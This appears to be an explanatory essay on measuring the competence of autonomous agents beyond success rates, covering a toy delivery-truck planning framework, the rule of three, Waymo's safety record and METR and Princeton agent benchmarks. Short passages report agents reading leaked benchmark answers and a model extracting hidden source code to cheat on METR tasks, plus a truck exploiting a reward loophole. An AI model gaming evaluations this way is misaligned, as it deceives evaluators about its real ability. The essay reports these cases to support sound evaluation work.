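# Judging the competence of autonomous agents beyond their task success

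## What is the difference between competence and success at tasks?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. Examples include delivery robots, programs that learn a game by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and language models that browse the web or edit files for someone. People usually judge such a system by its success rate, the share of its attempts at a set of tasks that a checker marks as successful. Competence is broader than this. It is the degree to which an agent can reach a stated standard under stated conditions, on one task or a range of tasks. Roboticists often write "competency", which Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) use interchangeably with "proficiency" in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*.

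A success rate is evidence of competence, and for many systems it is most of the available evidence. But it covers only the tasks and conditions in the test, and it doesn't show how the agent succeeded. An agent can therefore be less or more competent than its score suggests.

### Judging machines as if they were people

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued for more than a decade that people misjudge machines because they judge them the way they judge one another. Brooks (2017) gives everyday examples of how people judge one another. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions and gets a sensible answer in his own language decides that the stranger can probably also explain how to pay on the bus. A customer who asks for an electrical fitting and is sent to the garden tools takes her next question to a different shop assistant. Both infer a much larger set of abilities from one performance.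 This inference is usually right about people, because human abilities occur together in familiar combinations.

A machine can do a task well without the related abilities that a person who does it would have. In 2017 an image-labelling system could correctly label a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who can do that can also describe the shape of a Frisbee and rule out a three-month-old as a player, but the system could only label more photographs. Current models answer such questions easily. Rodney Brooks applied the same argument to GPT-3 and GPT-4 in 2023, warning that a program's competence can be narrower than that of any person who performs equally well. He later made it the first of three "laws" in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, adding that observers' estimates of general competence are usually far too high. The essay also insists that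 language models cannot reason at all. Later models have made that claim outdated, but the argument about inferring competence from performance does not depend on it, because even a very capable machine can have its strengths where a human observer would not look for them.

In an older example, from *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) put chess programs "nowhere near human level competence at chess", although they play better than any human. He argued that a program could not explain why a move was good, except by pointing to the positions it led to, and could teach a pupil only by playing against him. Whether that is fair depends on what competence at chess means. The programs of 2015 were more competent than any human if it means winning games, but not if it includes teaching the game. These verdicts do not conflict, and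 the argument remains unclear until someone specifies which standard applies.

### Failures that hide an ability

Brooks worries that people who see a machine succeed will credit it with too much, but people can also make the opposite mistake when they see it fail. The psychologist Chaz Firestone discusses this second mistake in a paper on image recognition, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), using a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Firestone defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Tiredness, poor memory or a badly designed test can prevent knowledge from showing in behaviour.

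Psychologists separate competence from task success by changing the test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When experimenters instead showed them objects floating without support, the babies stared longer than they did at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that the floating surprised them. Changing the test can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because signing removed the obvious obstacle of speech, his failure made the case for a missing ability much stronger.

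Firestone found both patterns in machines. Some image classifiers of the time confidently labelled meaningless visual noise "crossword puzzle", an error people seem unlikely to make. But the classifier had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the noise images and a short list of the same labels, people tended to choose the machine's answer more often than chance would predict. By contrast, networks that could learn to judge whether two shapes touched stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and none of the usual explanations other than a lack of competence applied.

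A language model can also fail a test for reasons other than a lack of competence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses the well-known failure to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". A language model receives text as tokens, chunks that often span several letters, so it does not receive each letter separately. A model may also assign the highest probability to the right answer but fail because it cannot produce the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that a single test result can neither establish a capacity nor rule it out.

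Accuracy can overstate or understate a model's competence, and both can happen in one experiment. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's account of her keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, describes an example. Her group gave leading models of that year simple grid puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few before-and-after examples and applies it to a new grid. The group also asked for the rule in words. When the models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. In the other cases, accuracy overstated what the models had grasped, because they relied on a wrong rule that happened to work or on one that fitted the examples but missed the concept behind the puzzle. When the group presented the puzzles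 as images, the models sometimes stated the right rule but failed to draw the grid, for instance because they misjudged its size, so accuracy understated what they had grasped. A stated rule is only a self-report, but Mitchell found that the rules almost always matched the grids the models produced.

Competence in Firestone's sense is a fact about a system's internals. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs a definition that also includes the conditions the agent will work under. For example, if a model will always have to count letters from tokens, with no other tool, its failure to count them is a real limit for the user, however superficial the cause. The limit disappears if the model can run a line of code.

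### A truck, a gang and a reward function

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives such a definition, along with a toy problem. The paper's larger aim is to have planning agents assess their own competence, but its definitions apply no matter who does the assessing.

A driverless truck carries doughnuts across a road network. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and will steal the doughnuts if it intercepts the truck. Ground sensors give some indication of where the gang is. A direct route is faster but risks an ambush, while a longer one may let the sensors locate the gang first. A human dispatcher oversees the operation. She does not know the software in detail, but she can call off the run before it starts.

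The truck's software treats this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of making a series of choices under uncertainty. Its ingredients are:

- **States**, the possible situations. Here a state is the position of the truck together with the position of the gang.
- **Actions**. The truck can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put.
- A **transition model**, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In some of the simulations the truck reaches the intersection it aims for only 70 per cent of the time. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, and not on the route that led there.
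- A **reward function**, which assigns a number to what happens. The truck loses 100 points for each step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and gains 1,000 if it arrives.

A truck that arrives after five steps on the road collects 500 points. If the gang catches it after five steps, it ends with minus 1,500 points. Israelsen and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily, and a designer who wanted a more cautious truck would choose different ones.

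A policy is the rule by which the truck picks an action in each state. The software compares policies by their value, which is the total reward a policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Value is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value.

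The algorithm that looks for this policy is the solver. One classic solver, value iteration, sweeps through every combination of state and action again and again until its estimates settle. That guarantees an optimal policy and takes far too long on large problems. Real systems therefore often use approximations such as Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures from the present state to a limited depth. With more time it finds better policies. (All of this assumes that the truck knows where the gang is. If the sensors leave doubt, the software has to plan over probabilities of where the gang might be, which is harder.)

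### Competent at what, for whom, and where?

In the truck example, the agent is the software, meaning its algorithms, models and data, including any approximations the solver makes. The vehicle and its processor belong to the context, along with the road network, sensors, traffic and weather, so an overheating processor changes the context but not the agent. The two are separated because the same software can run on a whole fleet of vehicles, or on a different machine altogether, and do well on one and badly on another.

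Outcomes are the results of the agent's actions that someone wants to measure, such as delivery time, the number of interceptions, the number of damaged doughnuts and the truck's courtesy to other road users. The evaluator is whoever wants to measure them. This could be the dispatcher, the bakery's owner, an engineer, a city official or a piece of software, including the agent itself.

The evaluator has a competence standard, the level of outcome or behaviour that she requires. It might be a maximum delivery time, a minimum rate of successful deliveries or an acceptable number of police tickets. This standard is separate from the reward function, which helps the solver find a policy that the evaluator then judges against the standard. Since evaluators hold different standards, the bakery can find the truck competent while the city, which has received many complaints, does not.

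Competence is the degree to which the agent can meet the standard in the context. Israelsen and colleagues give an example of a fully specified claim: with this software configuration on this road network, the truck can safely avoid the gang over 80 kilometres, carrying 200 kilograms of doughnuts at no more than 50 kilometres an hour, while the sensors operate between 0 and 30 degrees Celsius. This is much more useful to a dispatcher than a 90 per cent success rate without conditions. Some changes to the claim hardly matter, such as replacing the doughnuts with bread. But a new demand to save fuel or obey every speed limit could matter a great deal if the designers never planned for it.

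The claim still concerns only what the agent achieves. The framework also covers how the agent achieves it and splits the assessment into five factors.

| Factor | What it asks | For the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcomes | Are the likely results of this policy good enough? | Will it usually arrive in time and avoid the gang? |
| Solver quality | Do the solver's approximations suit this task? | Does the search look far enough ahead for a map of this size? |
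| Model validity | Does the agent's model match the real world closely enough? | Does the real gang move as the transition model predicts? |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Does the agent's version of the task reflect what the user wants? | Does the reward function penalise what the dispatcher minds? |
| Past experience | What can earlier attempts at similar tasks teach? | How did the truck fare on this network before? |

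The first factor covers what the agent achieves, which can include conduct, such as keeping a certain distance from the gang. The other four concern how the agent achieves it, and improving one of them can make another worse. A transition model that divides time and space more finely may match the real roads better, but the solver then needs more simulations to find a good policy, and its quality may drop without extra computing power. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete. They work out detailed calculations only for expected outcomes and solver quality, so the other three factors are, for now, closer to a list of things to check.

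### Four causes behind one score

Suppose the dispatcher marks a run as a success if the truck arrives in time without being captured, and as a failure otherwise. Two kinds of success and two kinds of failure will mislead her about competence.

The truck can succeed by luck if it takes the shortest road with no regard for the gang and the gang's motorcycles happen to break down. More runs do not necessarily rule out luck. If the motorcycles stay out of order for the whole week of testing, the truck will build up an excellent record but start to fail once they are repaired.

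An agent can also exploit a loophole in its reward function. The rewards depend only on where the truck and the gang are, not on the condition of the cargo. Each step saved is worth 100 points, so a shortcut over broken paving beats a smoother, longer road even if it ruins every doughnut. The solver has done its job perfectly, and the dispatcher counts the trip as a success because her check also ignores the cargo's condition. Inspecting the doughnuts would have revealed the problem.

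Failures can also mislead, because an agent may fail even when it makes the best available decisions. In one simulated delivery problem, Israelsen and colleagues gave the truck an optimal policy and ran it 10,000 times. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than it arrived. On another map the truck could not reach the goal without being caught, and on a third, with several escape routes, the same kind of policy did well. By the definition above, the truck on the first map is not competent to a standard of, say, nine deliveries in ten. But neither is any other agent with the same vehicle and information, so replacing the software would waste money. The dispatcher needs a different route or starting point, or a lower standard.

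Too little computing time produces failures that look the same to the dispatcher as failures with other causes. A deeper search takes more computation, so a slow processor or a tight deadline forces the solver to look fewer moves ahead. On a network of 13 intersections, searches of six to ten moves all did about as well as the nine-move reference search, while searches of one to three moves did much worse. On a network of 45 intersections, searches of seven and ten moves fell far behind a reference search of 25, so the same solver could be adequate on the small map and inadequate on the large one. Looking further ahead did not always help, since a one-move search came fairly close to the reference on the large map. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that the middling searches detected just enough danger to make the truck hesitate and lose points by loitering, while the one-move search kept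 it moving.

In this example, each truck has a different one of these problems, and every truck completes 50 out of 100 deliveries. The figures below are invented but possible under this set-up.

| Truck | Successes in 100 runs | Change one thing | Successes after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | 50 | Repair the gang's motorcycles | 20 |
| Exploits a loophole | 50 | Count only runs with intact doughnuts | 5 |
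| Faces too hard a task | 50 | Allow unlimited computing time | 50 |
| Has too little computing time | 50 | Allow unlimited computing time | 90 |

The dispatcher cannot tell the four trucks apart by looking at the second column, yet each needs a different response. She should distrust the first truck's record, have someone rewrite the second truck's reward function, send the third by another road, and buy a better processor for the fourth.

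The last column also consists of success rates, so an evaluator can use outcomes to tell the four trucks apart by varying the right condition or checking the right thing. That is easy in a toy problem, where every part is visible. But the designers of a real agent rely on so many assumptions that, as Israelsen and colleagues point out, nobody can list them all or know beforehand which will matter. An evaluator who has never thought about the motorcycles, for example, won't think to repair them and test the trucks again.

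## How much does a success rate establish?

A dispatcher has good reasons to start with a success rate, even though the four trucks show how it can mislead her. She can check it, and colleagues who disagree about how clever a truck is will still agree on whether the doughnuts arrived. She can also use it to compare systems that work very differently inside, such as a planner that searches ahead and a network that learned by trial and error. Most importantly, it measures deliveries, which are what she bought the truck for. Anyone who claims that an agent understands its surroundings also has to test that claim, usually by predicting where the agent will succeed and where it will fail.

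### Three hundred clean runs

An agent's success rate estimates its chance of succeeding, under the same conditions, at another task drawn in the same way as the test tasks. If the dispatcher picks 100 of the year's orders at random and the truck delivers 90, then 90 per cent is a fair estimate for the rest. But with only 100 orders, the true figure could easily lie anywhere from about 83 to 95 per cent.

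Even a perfect score leaves room for failure, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose the agent fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of one success is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 5 per cent fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

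Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 per cent. An agent that fails once in every thousand runs would pass the same test without a failure about three times in four, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from an agent that never fails. A single failure in the 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

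The rule fails if the trials are not independent, as with the lucky truck, whose runs all depended on the same broken motorcycles.

### Driving to safety

The rule requires a very large number of trials when the failures that matter are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to driverless cars. In 2013 human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. When the report came out, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

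A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, and the number of miles it must drive then grows. To estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent, an evaluator has to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The last row of the table assumes that the fleet is 20 per cent safer than people and gives the distance it must drive to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it.

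| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than people, given no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

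Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone. They also noted that a car's safety becomes harder to demonstrate as the car gets safer, because there are fewer failures to count.

### A good record and a stopped school bus

Ten years later one company, Alphabet's robotaxi firm Waymo, has driven a comparable distance. Its published crash record covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five American urban areas up to the end of June 2026. Compared with human benchmarks, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or worse, whoever was at fault. The 82 per cent reduction works out at about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had over 1,000.

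This record establishes a good deal about injuries. It covers well over the 161 million miles in the table, and the difference from human drivers is four times the 20 per cent that Kalra and Paddock assumed. It still establishes little about deaths alone, because only about three would be expected in the distance driven at the human rate of 2013. The result also applies only to the kind of driving that produced it, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads mapped beforehand. Waymo does its own analysis, although some of the research has passed peer review and the company has to report its crashes to federal authorities.

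During the same period, the cars repeatedly mishandled stops for school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would in some circumstances move off again while its signals were still on. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases using cameras on its buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of them occurred after Waymo sent the district a letter on 5 November 2025 reassuring it about software updates.

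Waymo announced a recall a month later and, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), also cited its record of twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers. The recall updated the software on 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents. On 12 January 2026 another Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin, bringing the district's total to 24, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine more incidents since the previous May (Education Week, 2026).

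So a good aggregate record can coexist with a specific gap in ability. Waymo said that nobody had reported an injury in these incidents, so none of them added to the count of injury crashes. A measure that covered the full range of outcomes, including near misses, might have registered them. Encounters with stopped school buses are also uncommon. Suppose, with invented figures, that one trip in a thousand involves a stopped school bus and that the car drives off too early every time. It still handles 99.9 per cent of its trips correctly, and a random test of 300 trips will miss the fault about three times in four. An evaluator who wants to know how the car handles stopped school buses should test that situation directly.

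Whether the gap amounts to incompetence depends on the standard. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports Waymo's claim that its mid-November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. If so, the cars meet the standard of the average driver, who also passes school buses at times, but not that of Texas law or the school district. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road on school-day mornings and afternoons.

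### Two ways to score 90 per cent

An average can also hide how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. Two agents might each succeed in 90 per cent of attempts. One always solves the same nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, while the other has a one in ten chance of failing each time it attempts any task.

| | Always solves nine tasks in ten | Solves any task nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
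| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| One random task, eight attempts: all succeed | 90% | 43% |
| One random task, eight attempts: at least one succeeds | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Eight random tasks, one attempt each: all succeed | 43% | 43% |

The 43 per cent is 0.9 to the eighth power. The two agents look identical in the last row because each has a one in ten chance of failing any new task. Only repeated attempts at the same task show the difference between them, and many published scores come from a single attempt at each task.

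This difference affects what a user should do. A shop that needs the same report every morning can try the first agent once and then either rely on it or give up, and rerunning it after a failure wastes money. Rerunning the second agent after a failure is the right response, provided that someone can tell a good report from a bad one. If nobody can, the shop will have at least one bad report in more than half of all eight-day stretches.

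Real agents fall somewhere between the two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it keeps up to date. On software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest.

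### Accuracy and reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University propose twelve metrics to measure what an average success rate leaves out. They based the metrics on categories borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Over repeated runs, does the agent get the same result, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and spend about the same amount? |
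| Robustness | Does accuracy hold up when tools fail, when data arrive in another format, and when the user words the request differently? |
| Predictability | Does stated confidence match the actual success rate (calibration)? Is it higher for successes than for failures (discrimination)? How large is the average squared error of the forecasts (the Brier score)? |
| Safety | How often does the agent keep to the rules, and how serious are the breaches when it doesn't? |

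The consistency metric is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. The value for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With enough runs, an agent that always succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest would score 1, while an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task would score 0.64.

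Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The group also reworded each task in five ways, gave tools a 20 per cent chance of failing, changed the format of data, and asked the agent after each task how confident it was. A language model judged rule violations.

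Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability, the average of the first three groups, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores averaged over both benchmarks, shows that accuracy and reliability are only loosely connected. The most accurate agent solved 80.0 per cent of its tasks and scored 0.77 for consistency, barely more than the 0.76 scored by an agent that solved 27.6 per cent.

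The overall score makes weak agents look better than they are. An agent that fails a task five times out of five counts as perfectly consistent on it, and the least accurate agent in the study, at 16.7 per cent, was more consistent than several that solved over half their tasks. Most models also scored near the maximum for coping with broken tools and changed formats, so they had little room to improve there. Some of the slow progress therefore comes from how the score is built, and the separate metrics are more informative. Calibration and safety improved clearly, but many models still did worse when the user reworded the request, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways of attempting a task.

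One objection is that reliability will improve on its own as accuracy rises, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They also accept that consistency is sometimes undesirable, for instance in a brainstorming tool. Their results rest on two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and could differ with another set-up. Even so, an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable where its output takes effect without a check.

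Even the accuracy figures needed an audit. Before publishing the final version, the Princeton group found that agents could read the correct GAIA answers in a file they had access to, and that in many cases agents had gone straight to a website hosting a copy of them. The group blocked access to both.

### Success measured in human hours

A percentage means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks were. METR's time horizon is an attempt to solve this by expressing success in units of human working time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, mostly with a program checking the results. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t:

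chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. β sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds, on average, at half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The agent usually finishes such a task much faster than a person does, and the horizon does not measure how long it can work alone.

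The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. When METR (2026) reviewed its statistics in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate and little more than one hour at 80 per cent. METR does not publish a horizon for 99 per cent because estimating one would require many more very short tasks. By the rule of three, about 300 independent tasks, all completed without failure, are needed to support a claim of 99 per cent success at a single task length. METR's whole collection had around 230 tasks of all lengths in the first half of 2026.

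METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length, or horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Fifteen months earlier, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

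The growth trend in METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. In METR's own review, the choice of tasks mattered most. Leaving out the public tasks, which are a minority, cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. The Decoder noted that only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, although Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was already in that range. The November update added much longer tasks.

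Equal multiples of human time are also not equal steps in difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

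The result also depends on what counts as a success. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

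Finally, the horizon covers work that resembles METR's tasks, which are mainly self-contained software problems with clear criteria. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knows a project would often be faster. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The November update added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of these tasks required models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

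## Can richer outcome measures put a number on competence?

A success rate discards most of what happened in each run. If the dispatcher requires the truck to arrive within ten steps, arriving on the eleventh step and losing the whole cargo to the gang both count as failures. A measure that recorded how far each run beat or missed her requirement would use more of the evidence. It would also fit the definition of competence better, since competence is a matter of degree.

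Israelsen and colleagues developed such a measure for planning agents, called outcome assessment. The software simulates the task many times before the truck leaves, compares the full distribution of results with the evaluator's standard, and expresses the comparison as a single number between −1 and 1.

### Why the agent's own value is not enough

The truck's software already has a number for the truck's expected performance, which is the value of its policy. Israelsen and colleagues give three reasons why it would work badly for an evaluator to set a minimum for this value.

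The value is an average, so policies with the same value can carry different risks. Suppose a fast truck arrives after five steps in 80 per cent of runs, and the gang catches it after five steps in the rest. Under the rewards given earlier, it scores 500 points when it arrives and minus 1,500 when it is caught, which averages 100. A cautious truck that always arrives after nine steps scores 100 every time. (The figures are invented and leave out discounting.) A dispatcher who has to explain robberies to the bakery will prefer the cautious truck.

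The value also mixes gains with losses. Deliveries, captures and steps on the road all go into one sum, and an evaluator who sees only the sum can't separate them. If she mainly wants to avoid captures, she has no good way to choose the minimum, because the same average can come with many captures or none.

Finally, the scale is arbitrary. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the truck makes the same choices, but its value is ten times as high. Designers usually adjust the rewards until the truck behaves as they want, so the numbers are more like settings than measurements of anything the dispatcher cares about.

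Strict evaluation is also difficult in practice because the software has a separate value for every state, and the evaluator would need a minimum for each. Even 13 intersections give 169 combinations of positions for the truck and the gang, many of which may never occur.

### A score relative to the standard

The remedy is a second utility function that measures the gap between the outcomes the agent produces and those the evaluator wants. The agent does not use this function to choose actions, so the evaluator can design it after the policy exists, without worrying about whether a solver could optimise it.

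Israelsen and colleagues want this function to resemble the way people judge uncertain results. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed, people judge a result as a gain or loss from a reference point. They tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and to give extreme results too much weight. Applying the full theory would require separate curves for each user, so the group borrowed a simpler tool that financial analysts use to compare investments.

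Call the outcome of a run z and the standard s. Two averages, known as partial moments, describe how the outcomes lie around the standard:

U = the average of (z − s), counting every run below the standard as 0

L = the average of (s − z), counting every run above the standard as 0

With f(z) as the probability density of the outcomes, U is the integral of (z − s)f(z) from s upwards, and L is the integral of (s − z)f(z) up to s. The ratio U/L is 1 when gains and losses balance, but it has no upper limit, which makes it awkward to read. The group therefore converts it to

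score = (Uᵏ − Lᵏ) / (Uᵏ + Lᵏ)

where k sets how sharply the score changes when gains and losses are nearly equal. With k = 1 this is simply (U − L)/(U + L). It is 1 if every outcome beats the standard, −1 if every outcome misses it, and 0 if the two sides balance.

One of the group's test cases is an agent that gains 25 or loses 5 with equal chance, measured against a standard of zero. U is half of 25, or 12.5, and L is half of 5, or 2.5. Their ratio is 5 and the score is 10/15, or two thirds. The agent succeeds only half the time, but its score is well above zero because its successes are much larger than its failures.

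The score also separates the two trucks that have the same value. The cautious truck never falls below zero and scores 1. For the fast truck, U is 400 and L is 300, so it scores 100/700, or about 0.14.

U − L equals the average outcome minus the standard, and U + L is the average distance from the standard, whether above or below. The score is therefore positive when the average outcome is above the standard and negative when it is below. Unlike the average, the score corrects for spread and doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, provided that the standard is rescaled with them.

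This correction conflicts with another of the group's requirements, that a policy with a higher value should ideally also get a higher score. If the fast truck improved to 85 arrivals in 100, it would average 200 points, twice as many as the cautious truck, but score only 0.31. A measure that strictly met the requirement could not reflect risk, because it would have to give equal scores to any two policies with equal values, which are the policies an evaluator needs help telling apart.

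### Two agents that both score 0.5

Very different agents can still get the same score. Suppose one agent, like an insurer, gains 1 point in 99 per cent of runs and loses 33 in the remaining 1 per cent. Another, like a gambler, gains 27 points in 10 per cent of runs and loses 1 in the other 90 per cent. Against a standard of zero, the insurer has U = 0.99 and L = 0.33, while the gambler has U = 2.7 and L = 0.9. U/L is 3 for both agents, so both score 0.5.

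Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest several extensions. One is to raise each margin to a power before averaging. With an exponent of 0, the score depends only on how often the agent beats or misses the standard. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary score, and 2 squares the margins, so large ones count for much more. Another extension is to calculate the score for a range of standards, which gives a profile instead of a single figure. The table shows how these changes affect the invented agents' scores.

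| Measure | Insurer | Gambler |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99% | 10% |
| Average outcome | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary score (exponent 1, standard 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exponent 0 | 0.98 | −0.8 |
| Exponent 2 | −0.83 | 0.98 |
| Standard lowered to −2 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Standard raised to 2 | −1 | −0.04 |

An exponent of 0 suits tasks that either succeed or fail, and those where the margin does not matter. But with k = 1, the score is then twice the success rate minus one, so it adds no information beyond the success rate. An exponent of 2 exposes the insurer's rare disaster but also rewards the gambler's rare jackpot, and the group warns that such figures are harder for non-specialists to interpret. The two exponents rank the agents in opposite orders. A hospital and a venture capitalist could reasonably choose different rankings, so the evaluator has to decide which exponent fits the intended use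 before interpreting the score.

The profile is easier to explain. Lowering the standard to −2 shows that the gambler never loses more than 2 points but the insurer sometimes does. Raising it to 2 shows that the insurer never gains that much.

A profile also shows which agents only just succeed. An agent that beats the standard by one point in every run has an ordinary score of 1, the same as an agent that always beats it by a thousand. Engineers usually want to know when the margin is small, because a slight change in conditions could then make the agent fail. If the evaluator raises the standard by two points, the first agent's score falls from 1 to −1, while the second agent's stays at 1.

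None of these refinements helps if the disaster is missing from the data. An evaluator who watches the insurer for 100 runs has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no loss and so calculating a score of 1. With 300 runs the chance is still about 5 per cent, as the rule of three implies. Missing the loss distorts the ordinary score more than the success rate, because it doubles the insurer's score but raises its measured success rate by only one percentage point. An evaluator can simulate enough runs to make such gaps unlikely, as long as the simulation includes whatever causes the disaster.

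### The truck on three maps

Israelsen and colleagues set the standard in their delivery simulations at zero points, the score of a truck that arrives in ten steps without being caught.

On the map where the truck had an optimal policy but the gang still caught it slightly more often than it arrived, the rewards over 10,000 runs formed two separate peaks, one for arrivals and one for captures. An average falls between the peaks and can describe a result the truck hardly ever gets. The outcome score was below zero, which fairly reflects that the truck was more likely to fail than to succeed.

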